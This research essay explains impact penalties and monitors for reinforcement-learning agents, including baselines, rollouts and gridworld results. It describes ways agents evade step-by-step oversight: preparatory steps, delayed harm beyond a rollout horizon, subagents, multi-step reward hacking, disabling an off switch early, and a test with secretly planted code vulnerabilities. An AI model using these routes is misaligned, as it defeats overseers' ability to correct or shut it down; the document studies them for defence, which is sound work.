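# How delayed effects, commitments and successor agents escape step-by-step oversight

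## Judging an agent one action at a time

Step-by-step oversight means judging an artificial agent by examining each of its actions as it happens. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as one that controls a box-carrying robot, one that plays a video game, or a language model with free use of somebody's computer. Checking single actions is appealing because each one is small, and an overseer who catches a bad one early enough can still stop it.

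Judging each action by its immediate results can miss delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One time step later the vase is still intact in the air, so a judge who looks for damage finds none. When the vase hits the ground, the agent is already doing something else, or nothing, and the vase would break whatever the agent did at that point. The later actions therefore look blameless too, and every action passes even though the agent caused the vase to break.

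Designers can build such a judge in two ways. They can add an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward (the number it learns to maximize) by an amount that grows with the disturbance an action causes. Or they can place a monitor between the agent and the world to approve or block each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an early monitor, a "shield" that checks each action a learning agent selects and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for today's coding agents, with an automated classifier in place of the shield.

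### The vocabulary

Most of the exact theory is about penalties, and it comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Researchers in this field describe the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in a state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

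The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward.

One action has a special part to play. This is the no-op, written ∅, with which the agent does nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. They then write the penalized reward as

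r(s,a) − β·d(s;s′)

In the penalty term, s is the state the action led to, and s′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight on that deviation. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) fit most proposals in the literature into this formula.

A penalty, unlike a ban, lets an agent take an irreversible action when the reward is large enough. A ban on every irreversible action would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a well-chosen β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot would save by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for a finished omelette.

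### From one baseline to the next

The simplest choice for s′ is the state in which the agent started. This works as long as only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right each time the agent acts, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

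An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent is penalized when the customer eats. Agents with this baseline removed the sushi when the penalty measured deviation by relative reachability or by attainable utility, two measures explained below. The authors call this interference. Their 2020 paper defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if it can do better than by following the default policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is set to zero and only the reward or penalty for side effects remains.

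The inaction baseline removes this incentive by setting s′ to the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. The default outcome need not be good, because the baseline is meant to filter out whatever the agent did not cause.

But suppose the agent's task is to change the default outcome. In a second test world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Once the vase is safe, the actual world differs from the baseline world, where the vase breaks, and the agent loses points for that difference at every remaining step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and the episode lasts 20 steps, an agent that rescues the vase on step 2 and then stands still loses 18 points. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt after earning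 the 50 points, the vase breaks as it would have in the baseline world, and the penalties stop.

This is offsetting, and it occurred in the experiments. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the bad one. With the inaction baseline and a discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent scored 0, because the penalty had taught it to destroy the vase it was meant to save. Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing one's own effects is not always wrong. It depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task or only a by-product, and the inaction baseline rewards undoing both.

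*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addressed the problem with the stepwise inaction baseline. At every step, s′ is reset to the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. From then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Doing nothing always carries a penalty of exactly zero.

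Penalties with this baseline did well in both the sushi and the vase world. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes both papers, reports that two teams ran such comparisons separately and got similar results. The evidence is modest, because the worlds are grids of only a few squares. In the relative reachability experiments, the agent also had a perfect model of what a no-op would do, and β was tuned for the best performance in each world.

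The stepwise baseline has its own drawback, which appears when the agent itself puts the vase on the belt. Right after that action, the vase is whole. It breaks a few steps later, but by then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. Resetting the baseline at each step removes offsetting, but it also means the agent isn't held responsible for anything it set going more than one step ago. The usual fix is a rollout, which predicts the next several states under a policy of doing nothing.

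Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too.

### Measuring the deviation

After fixing the baseline, the designer still has to choose d. An early candidate was unreachability, or how hard it is to get from the current state back to the baseline. But one irreversible act already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a second vase, or a hundredth, adds nothing to it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect".

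In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or, on a slightly shorter path, into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Even the sideways push was irreversible in the strict sense, because it left the agent on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty was therefore the same for both paths, so the agent took the shorter one and cornered the box.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one. Write R(s;x) for how easily the agent can reach state x from state s: it is the expected value of γᵣ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs on the best route and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. With γᵣ = 1 and no randomness in the world, R is simply 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The measure is the average loss over all states:

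d(s;s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′;x) − R(s;x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Take a room with four positions for the robot and two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, and with both vases whole the robot can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, only 8 remain within reach, and d = 8/16 = 0.5. If it breaks both, 4 remain, and d = 12/16 = 0.75. Unreachability would give 1 in either case. At β = 10, breaking the first vase costs 5 points, which is plenty to deter a robot that would save one point's worth of time, and too little to stop a robot with 50 points to earn.

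Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s,a) is the attainable utility: how much of reward i the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to a no-op,

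PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

and the agent receives

r(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

with λ in the role of β. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are two of these, and a robot that waits could collect 10 of the one and 6 of the other. If it pushes a crate aside, the figures become 7 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, or 5/16 ≈ 0.31 after scaling. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, a push that earns 1 point nets about 0.79.

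The penalty counts the 2 points of ability the robot gained because Turner and colleagues have shutdown in mind. An agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. The relative reachability experiments support this for the inaction baseline. Agents disabled an off switch when either measure counted only decreases, but left it alone when the measure counted every difference. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful change.

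In the grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were surprisingly enough to produce cautious behavior, although none had anything to do with side effects. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that abilities are related, so an action that ruins the agent's prospects for one goal tends to ruin them for many others.

Both formulas concern what the agent could still bring about, which changes the result for the falling vase. If the agent can't catch the vase, states with a whole vase on the windowsill become unreachable when it lets go, and relative reachability registers the loss immediately. On the conveyor belt, the agent could still lift the vase off for most of the ride, so no state is unreachable yet. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty is zero for putting the vase on the belt and for each no-op while it travels toward the edge. The measure misses a delayed harm only if the harm stays avoidable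 until after the action that caused it has been judged.

### How a plan can profit when no step looks bad

An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, not the immediate reward alone. The penalty is part of that sum. As Turner and colleagues put it, the penalized reward defines a new decision process, and the agent then looks for the best policy in that process. The agent therefore tries to keep the penalty low over the long run by any available means, of which doing less damage is only one.

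For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent's work earns 1 point a step but draws a penalty of 0.5 each time. Working openly forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose the agent can instead begin with one preparatory step, which earns nothing and draws a penalty of 0.2 but makes all later work penalty-free. Preparing first is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8, so the agent prepares. Its later work has the same effects on the world as open work, but the penalty measures less of them. An agent that cared only about its next reward would work openly, because that earns 0.5 rather than −0.2.

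Replacing the penalty with a monitor does not help here. A monitor that blocks any action with an impact score above 0.3 would block the first step of the agent that works openly, but approve every action of the agent that prepared.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a wider class of such plans, which they call multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high return from a strategy its designers don't want, and at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. They expect these plans to be much harder to detect than a single bad action, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. The agent doesn't need to want to deceive anyone, because training pushes it toward whatever gives the highest total return over the whole trajectory (the full sequence of its observations and actions), and the preparatory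 step raises that total.

Such a preparatory step may start a slow process, like the vase on the belt, that continues while the agent does nothing. It may also be a commitment, which restricts what the agent can do later. If the penalty depends on the agent's abilities, giving up options it never meant to use can lower the penalty for everything else it does. Or the agent may build a subagent, a separate machine that acts without further commands, or pass its work to a successor. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that, under the stepwise baseline, the original agent can then take the no-op at every step and incur no penalty while the subagent pursues the reward for both of them.

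## How rollouts bring delayed effects into the penalty

Like relative reachability, attainable utility can miss delayed harm that the agent could still prevent, even though it already looks ahead. This happens because of how Qᵢ is defined.

Qᵢ(s,∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then maximizing reward i, whatever the real agent does after that. The AUP penalty therefore compares acting now with acting one step later, which is much weaker than comparing acting with not acting.

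The penalty for putting the vase on the conveyor belt is close to zero because an agent that cared only about whole vases would lift it off in time. But the real agent walks away without removing the vase, and it breaks.

### The off-switch example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the gap with a shutdown example. Their agent enters a final state, s_off, unless it disables an off switch during the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward, R_on, is 1 on every step the agent is still running. With γ = 0.996, the value from their experiments, an agent that runs forever receives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

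Disabling the switch at step 1 is therefore worth 250. Waiting at step 1 is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, whereas a comparison with an agent that really gets shut down would give 250. The penalty misses almost all of the effect because an agent that waits at step 1 can still disable the switch at step 2, and an agent devoted to R_on would do so.

The figure of 249 looks like an indexing slip. In the example, the agent is still running while it waits, so it collects 1 on that step too. It then disables the switch at step 2 and never enters s_off. Waiting is therefore also worth 250, and the gap is 0 rather than 1. A value of 249 would be right if the agent earned nothing while it waited. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the original figures. The slip doesn't hurt the argument. If anything, the one-step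 comparison does worse than the original figures imply, since it misses the disabled switch completely.

If the agent waits at step 1, step 2 is its last chance to disable the switch. Doing nothing then leads to shutdown, so it is worth only the 1 point for the current step, while disabling the switch is worth 250. The unscaled penalty for disabling it is therefore 249. Disabling it one step earlier has the same result but no penalty, so an agent that maximizes its penalized reward has an incentive to disable the switch early.

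Even a penalty of 1 would be far too small to deter the agent from disabling the switch. With λ = 0.67, it scales to 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003. In the experiments below, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. Ending the episode wipes out every auxiliary value, which incurs a penalty of λ and leaves the agent with 0.33. Subtracting another 0.003 for disabling the switch barely changes that total. An unscaled penalty of 250 would deter the agent because it scales to about 0.67, which is more than the 0.33 it stands to gain.

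### Letting both branches run

To include delayed effects, the penalty compares the attainable utilities at the ends of two rollouts instead of at their beginnings. The designer's model predicts both rollouts from the current state. One begins with the action under consideration and the other with a no-op. In both, the agent then stays idle, taking only no-ops, for the same number of steps.

In the off-switch example, the first branch ends with an agent that is still running and could collect 250. The second ends in s_off, where the agent can collect nothing, so the difference is the full 250. The agent can't avoid s_off in the second branch by acting at step 2, because the calculation now fixes that step as a no-op. Attainable utility still assumes an agent that pursues the auxiliary reward as well as possible, but only from the end of the rollout, by which time the agent is off or the vase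 is broken.

Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later time. This is simple to compute, but as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it misses anything that happens after that time. They compare the branches at all later times instead, with a quantity they call the rollout value:

RVₓ(s_t) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(s_{t+k}), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_{t+k} is the state after k no-ops, and x is a source of value. For relative reachability, x is a state and Vₓ measures how easily the agent can reach it. For attainable utility, x is an auxiliary reward and Vₓ is how much of it the agent could collect. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of Vₓ over the whole idle future, with more weight on the near part. The penalty is then

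Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

where s is the actual state, s′ the stepwise baseline and wₓ a weight. The function f either keeps only losses or counts every difference.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Let x be a state with a whole vase, and let Vₓ be 1 while the agent can still reach that state and 0 afterwards. If the agent leaves the vase alone, Vₓ and the rollout value both stay at 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, Vₓ runs 1, 1, 0, 0, and so on, because the agent can still grab the vase during the first two steps. The rollout value is then (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², so the loss is γ², or 0.81 with γ = 0.9. Without the rollout, the loss is 1 − 1 = 0.

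The entire penalty applies to the action that put the vase on the belt. If the agent does nothing on the next step, the actual state and the baseline state are the same, so their rollouts are identical and the penalty is zero. Because of the factor γ², the penalty shrinks as the delay grows, which may be a weakness.

In a deterministic world, nobody has to add up the infinite sum. Write I(s) for the state that follows s after one no-op, and split off the first term:

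RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

Krakovna and colleagues print this formula with (1 − γ) multiplying both terms, which doesn't match their definition. If Vₓ is 1 in every state, the weighted average must also be 1, but the printed version gives about 0.11 when γ = 0.9. Rollouts make no difference in a world where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, because there I(s) = s and the corrected recursion gives Vₓ(s).

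Rollouts also penalize delayed benefits. Suppose the agent puts the vase on the belt, for a penalty of 0.81, and takes it off again on the next step. If it had waited instead, the vase would have been one step from breaking, with a rollout value of 0.1. After the rescue, the value is 1. If f counts every difference, the agent incurs a further penalty of 0.9 for correcting its own mistake. If f counts only losses, the rescue adds no penalty, but neither does avoiding shutdown.

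### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with rollouts in five small gridworlds, each built around one side effect. In Options, the agent can push a box into a corner. In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person, and in Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to someone else.

In Correction, the off-switch world, the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two time steps. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to fail the task and let the shutdown happen. In all five worlds, the agent could see a reward of 1 for completing its task, but not the 2 points that the experimenters deducted for the side effect when they scored its performance.

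In each trial, an agent learned the values of 30 random auxiliary rewards over 6,000 episodes. The agents with rollouts were planners that searched nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. To compute the penalty for an action, they simulated the action and then no-ops until time step 9. The comparison also included an ordinary learner without a penalty, a learner with the one-step AUP penalty, and several planners, each with one design choice changed.

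| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, only decreases count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
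| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, only decreases count) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

AUP with rollouts was the only version to pass every test. The version without them failed only Correction, as the calculation predicts. It left the switch alone when λ was above 1, but only because reaching the goal then earned a negative reward, 1 − λ, so the agent never finished a task that ended the episode.

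Rollouts alone aren't enough either. The version that counted only decreases used rollouts and still disabled the switch. The version with the starting-state baseline failed for the same reason as the one without rollouts. The agent can still disable the switch from the starting state, so its attainable utilities there are already high, and staying on hardly changes them.

The length of the rollout did not affect the results, provided it was long enough to include the relevant events. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it used the stepwise baseline and counted every difference. They didn't test this, but the pattern in the table supports their prediction.

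The table doesn't isolate how much of AUP's success is due to the rollouts. In the first two rows, the agent without rollouts was a learner, while the agent with them was a planner with a perfect model, and the table has no planner with a one-step penalty. The missing rollouts are still the likely reason the learner failed one of the five worlds, because any agent with a one-step penalty, planner or not, would incur almost no penalty for disabling the switch early. The other four worlds provide little evidence about delay, since the learner passed those too.

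Krakovna and colleagues' experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of rollouts, because all of their stepwise penalties included them. In the box world nothing moves by itself, so the rollout value equals the ordinary value. The vase world tests offsetting, which a stepwise penalty discourages with or without a rollout. One version of relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the plain inaction baseline. It counted only losses of reachability and ignored how long it takes to reach a state, so lifting the vase off the belt incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset.

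Krakovna and colleagues couldn't run their recursion in the off-switch world because it assumes a deterministic environment, and that world isn't deterministic. For the stepwise baseline, they refer to Turner and colleagues' results instead. The two teams got different results there with a starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents didn't disable the switch, "probably because this is an irreversible action", but Turner and colleagues' agent did.

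So the case for rollouts rests on a convincing calculation and one small gridworld. Neither team built a more direct test, in which the agent could take a shortcut by putting a vase on the belt.

### SafeLife and a recent descendant

The next large test of AUP dropped rollouts. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green patterns stand for everything it should leave alone, and the reward doesn't depend on them. Cells next to the agent neither appear nor die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it.

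The penalty compared each action with a single no-op and used only one auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced by compressing what the agent saw into a single number. The agent learned the values for this reward from experience, so it didn't need a model of the game.

The side-effect score, however, compared the agent's effects with an inaction baseline over the whole episode, while the agent's own penalty used a forecast of one step. The score measured how far the green cells' final positions differed from where they would have been if the game had run on without the agent.

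AUP worked surprisingly well compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP caused 39% of PPO's side effects and received 111% of its reward. In the three static tasks, AUP's side effects were 28%, 63% and about 75% of PPO's, and it also received less reward in the task with the 63% figure. A simpler penalty, on any difference from the initial state, often caused fewer side effects than AUP in the static tasks, but it usually received no reward in the task with random new cells.

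This doesn't contradict the off-switch example. Wrecking a green pattern is often hard to undo, so the attainable utility changes as soon as the agent does it, even if the chaos takes many steps to spread. The researchers give a similar explanation, which again depends on abilities being related. As with a vase that nobody can catch, the penalty can capture this damage without a rollout. SafeLife had no situation like the off-switch example, in which the agent could still reverse the outcome one step later but wasn't going to. The researchers also expected trouble in worlds without a no-op, and with effects too far from the agent for its auxiliary values to reflect them.

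Published tests of rollout penalties from the past two years are hard to find, but the stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for an agent that estimates values in imagined situations and is penalized only for negative effects.

A descendant of AUP for language-model agents leaves rollouts out. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. After every decision, a controller updates the weight on the penalty:

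λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

where ℓ_t is the observed loss, α the rate of losses the designer will tolerate and η a step size. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful action and relaxes after harmless ones.

They tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent proposed three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. With α = 0.05, the system chose a patch with a planted vulnerability in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the most thorough patch raised those figures to 55.0% and 29.0%, while always taking the minimal one lowered them to 0% and 12.0%.

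A planted vulnerability is a delayed harm in the ordinary sense, since the code runs today and somebody may exploit it next year. The penalty includes no prediction of that exploit. It reflects the vulnerability only if an overseer gives the patch an unusual score, and each overseer saw the patch and four random files from the project.

Overman and Bayati's result about delay covers losses that are discovered late. If every loss is discovered within D steps, the guaranteed ceiling on the average loss rises by D/(t+1) after t+1 decisions. With D = 10 and 300 decisions, the increase is 3.3 percentage points, and it shrinks as decisions accumulate. Discovering a loss late makes the agent more careful afterwards, but it can't change the decision that caused the loss. A rollout is meant to include the predicted harm in the penalty before the agent acts, which matters most when even one such harm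 is unacceptable. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### What a rollout needs

These methods depend on a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Both gridworld teams had a perfect model because they had written the worlds themselves. Krakovna and colleagues left the problem of doing without such a model to future work. They also said that exact relative reachability, which compares all pairs of states, is intractable beyond gridworlds.

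An agent could in principle learn rollout values without a model. The recursion has the same form as the rules reinforcement learning agents use to learn ordinary values, so the agent could update its estimate of RVₓ whenever it waited. But to learn the pattern, it would have to repeatedly put vases on the belt and wait while they broke. This is fine in a simulator, but elsewhere the training would cause the damage the penalty is meant to prevent.

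Errors accumulate when a rollout uses a model. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all nine steps of a rollout are right only 63% of the time. An error that appears in both branches, such as a wrong weather forecast, largely cancels when the penalty subtracts one branch from the other. The damaging errors are about the difference the action makes. For example, if the model leaves out the edge of the belt, the vase stays whole in both branches and the agent is not penalized for putting it on the belt.

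The model must also predict what people will do. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch gets a large penalty only because the model predicts that somebody will otherwise shut the idle agent down. If the model assigns no probability to a shutdown, the agent is still running in both predicted branches, so disabling the switch again incurs no penalty.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with states, actions and transition probabilities. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Of the 107 that didn't match, 99 had the wrong number of final states, which is a problem for a method that depends on final states. Repeating the same request often gave a different model, and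 only 4 of the 45 pairings of a language model with a game matched the reference in all three runs.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers had switched off the language models' reasoning and some mismatches may be reasonable alternative ways to divide a situation into states. But the researchers compared each resulting model with its reference only up to three transitions from the start, so a model could pass that check and still be wrong about a vase that breaks on the fourth step or about the end of a nine-step rollout. They also didn't compute any penalties on the models. Djaffal and colleagues note that reachability and similar measures describe the model, so they are accurate about the real situation only as far as the model is.

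The designer also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. For the car on the winding road, a longer rollout of no-ops makes the problem worse, because both branches end in a crash whether or not the coffee is spilled. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one for every task. Only the agent itself is idle during the rollout, so a subagent that keeps working while the agent waits can change the comparison between the two branches.

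## Delayed effects that rollouts leave unpenalized

A rollout penalty misses some delayed harm even with a perfect model of the world, partly because the calculation has to either stop somewhere or give later effects less and less weight.

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the rollouts stopped at time step 9. A later harm can still add to the penalty if it is already unavoidable by then, such as the breaking of a vase that is in mid-air. But if the off-switch world gave the agent 12 steps to disable the switch instead of two, the idle branch would end at step 9 with the agent still running and the switch still within reach. An agent devoted to staying on could collect 250 from either branch, so disabling the switch would again carry no penalty.

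A comparison at a single moment also misses temporary harm. If an action cuts off a building's power from step 3 to step 7 and the branches are compared at step 9, the power is on in both.

Krakovna and colleagues' rollout value has no cutoff, but a permanent loss that begins k steps after the action counts for only γᵏ of its size. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. In the room with two vases, the penalty for breaking one immediately was 5 points at β = 10. If the agent can arrange for the vase to break 161 steps later, the penalty drops below 1 point and a shortcut worth 1 point outweighs it, which gives the agent a reason to delay harm.

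A γ closer to 1 helps with this. With γ = 0.999, a loss after 500 steps still counts for 0.61. But the weights must add up to 1, so more weight on the distant future leaves less for the near future. A harm that starts at once and lasts 10 steps counts for 1 − γ¹⁰, which is about 0.096 with γ = 0.99 and only 0.010 with γ = 0.999. A higher γ also requires the model to stay accurate for longer.

### The open door and the red light

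A longer horizon doesn't help when the task requires the agent to start the harmful process. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 5 points, ignoring the discount for delay, and is calculated using the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline state, where the door is still shut, so the agent loses 5 points.

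Now the agent is outside, and doing nothing would leave the door open. If it walks on, the vase breaks in both rollouts, so there is no further penalty. If it closes the door, the vase survives in that rollout but breaks in the one where it does nothing. A penalty on losses alone ignores this difference, while a penalty on every difference deducts another 5 points. Neither penalty returns the 5 points already deducted for a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the vase whole.

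The same problem can arise in traffic. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for driving to the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed, so doing nothing takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent loses points for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty. Stopping at the light for five steps would delay the reward and cut its discounted value by about 5% with γ = 0.99.

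No choice of β fixes this. A careful driver and a careless one lose the same number of points for accelerating, but the careful one also loses time, and perhaps more points, by braking. The careless trip is therefore worth more whenever β is low enough for the trip to be worthwhile, and at any higher β the agent never sets off.

The plain inaction baseline gives the right incentive in both examples. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the door would have stayed shut and the car parked. The agent therefore loses points at every later step for a broken vase or an injured pedestrian, which gives it a reason to close the door and stop at the light. Krakovna and colleagues recommended this baseline in 2020 for that reason, although their earlier paper had favored the stepwise one.

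But the inaction baseline also brings back offsetting, which is sometimes welcome. Closing the door is welcome because opening it was only a means of getting to the store. Breaking the rescued vase is not, because saving it was the purpose of the task. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the agent's incentive to close the door, while one that allows all offsetting lets the agent break the vase.

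| Baseline | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent keeps the rescued vase safe | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | yes | yes | no |

Experiments support the sushi and vase columns, except with some ways of measuring the deviation. The door column is based on an example that Krakovna and colleagues worked through on paper but didn't simulate.

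### Proposed ways out

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to discourage unwanted offsetting. Instead of earning 50 points once for lifting the vase off the belt, the agent could earn 2 points for every step the vase is off it. If the penalty for differing from the baseline is 1 point per step, the agent gains a net 1 point for each step the vase stays off the belt. They think it is reasonable to ask this of the designer because, although nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what it should do.

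This only needs a model that predicts what happens after no-ops. In the 2020 gridworlds, the agents learned such a model from the no-ops they had already tried, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but none of these gridworlds tested delayed harm.

Chance makes the inaction baseline harder to use. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the baseline averages over both possibilities, an intact vase has a reachability of 0.9. When the person does knock it over, the agent is penalized for losing that 0.9, so it has a reason to interfere with the person. Comparing the worlds with and without the agent's action under the same random outcomes would fix this, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator. Lindner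 and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, so that the agent incurs no penalty if the vase has a 10% chance of breaking whether or not the agent acts.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding states in which the task is done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent seek those states despite their side effects. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid shutdown. In the vase example, an agent switched off after step 5 of a 20-step episode forgoes 15 points, whereas with the one-time reward it would have had nothing left to earn.

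The shutdown objection seems the most serious, but it isn't decisive. With the inaction baseline, a penalty on every difference discouraged agents from disabling the off switch. The penalty would then oppose the reward, and the outcome would depend on which was larger.

Another option is to keep the one-time reward and restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent collects it. After the rescue, the new baseline world has the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to offset. On the trip to the store, the agent earns no reward until it arrives, so during the trip the baseline is still the house with its door shut, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

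This method also requires the designer to have a model of no-ops, including rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode. Without those rollouts, an agent could reach the store before the wind picked up, and the coming damage would become part of the new baseline. Rewards also have to be rare. If the designer tried to speed up learning by adding a reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open. With a reward at every step, the method becomes the stepwise baseline again.

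Another drawback of the inaction baseline is that the penalty depends on how much time has passed, because the idle world keeps changing, but standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The designer can add a clock to the state or use one randomly chosen state from the idle rollout as the baseline. Random sampling still needs only a model of no-ops, but the sampled state may come from the wrong moment. If the customer eats the sushi at step 5 and the sample comes from step 3, the meal counts as a deviation, and the agent again has a reason to take the dish.

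Designers can also change the rollout instead of the baseline. *(In)action rollouts* points out that the rollout policy can be something other than inaction, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy. They note that with no-op rollouts, an agent can jump but can't plan its landing. If the rollout follows the agent's own policy, opening the door incurs no penalty when the policy is to close it and a 5-point penalty when the policy is to walk away.

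That is the right incentive when the agent opens the door. Once outside, though, the agent can change its plan and walk on without penalty, because the vase then breaks in both rollouts. Its incentives are therefore inconsistent over time. The designer could instead compute one penalty at the start of the episode by running the agent's policy and the idle policy for the same random number of steps and comparing the results. This covers the whole plan, but an agent that changed its plan later would face no further penalty. Either version needs a complete model, which predicts the result of any action the agent might take.

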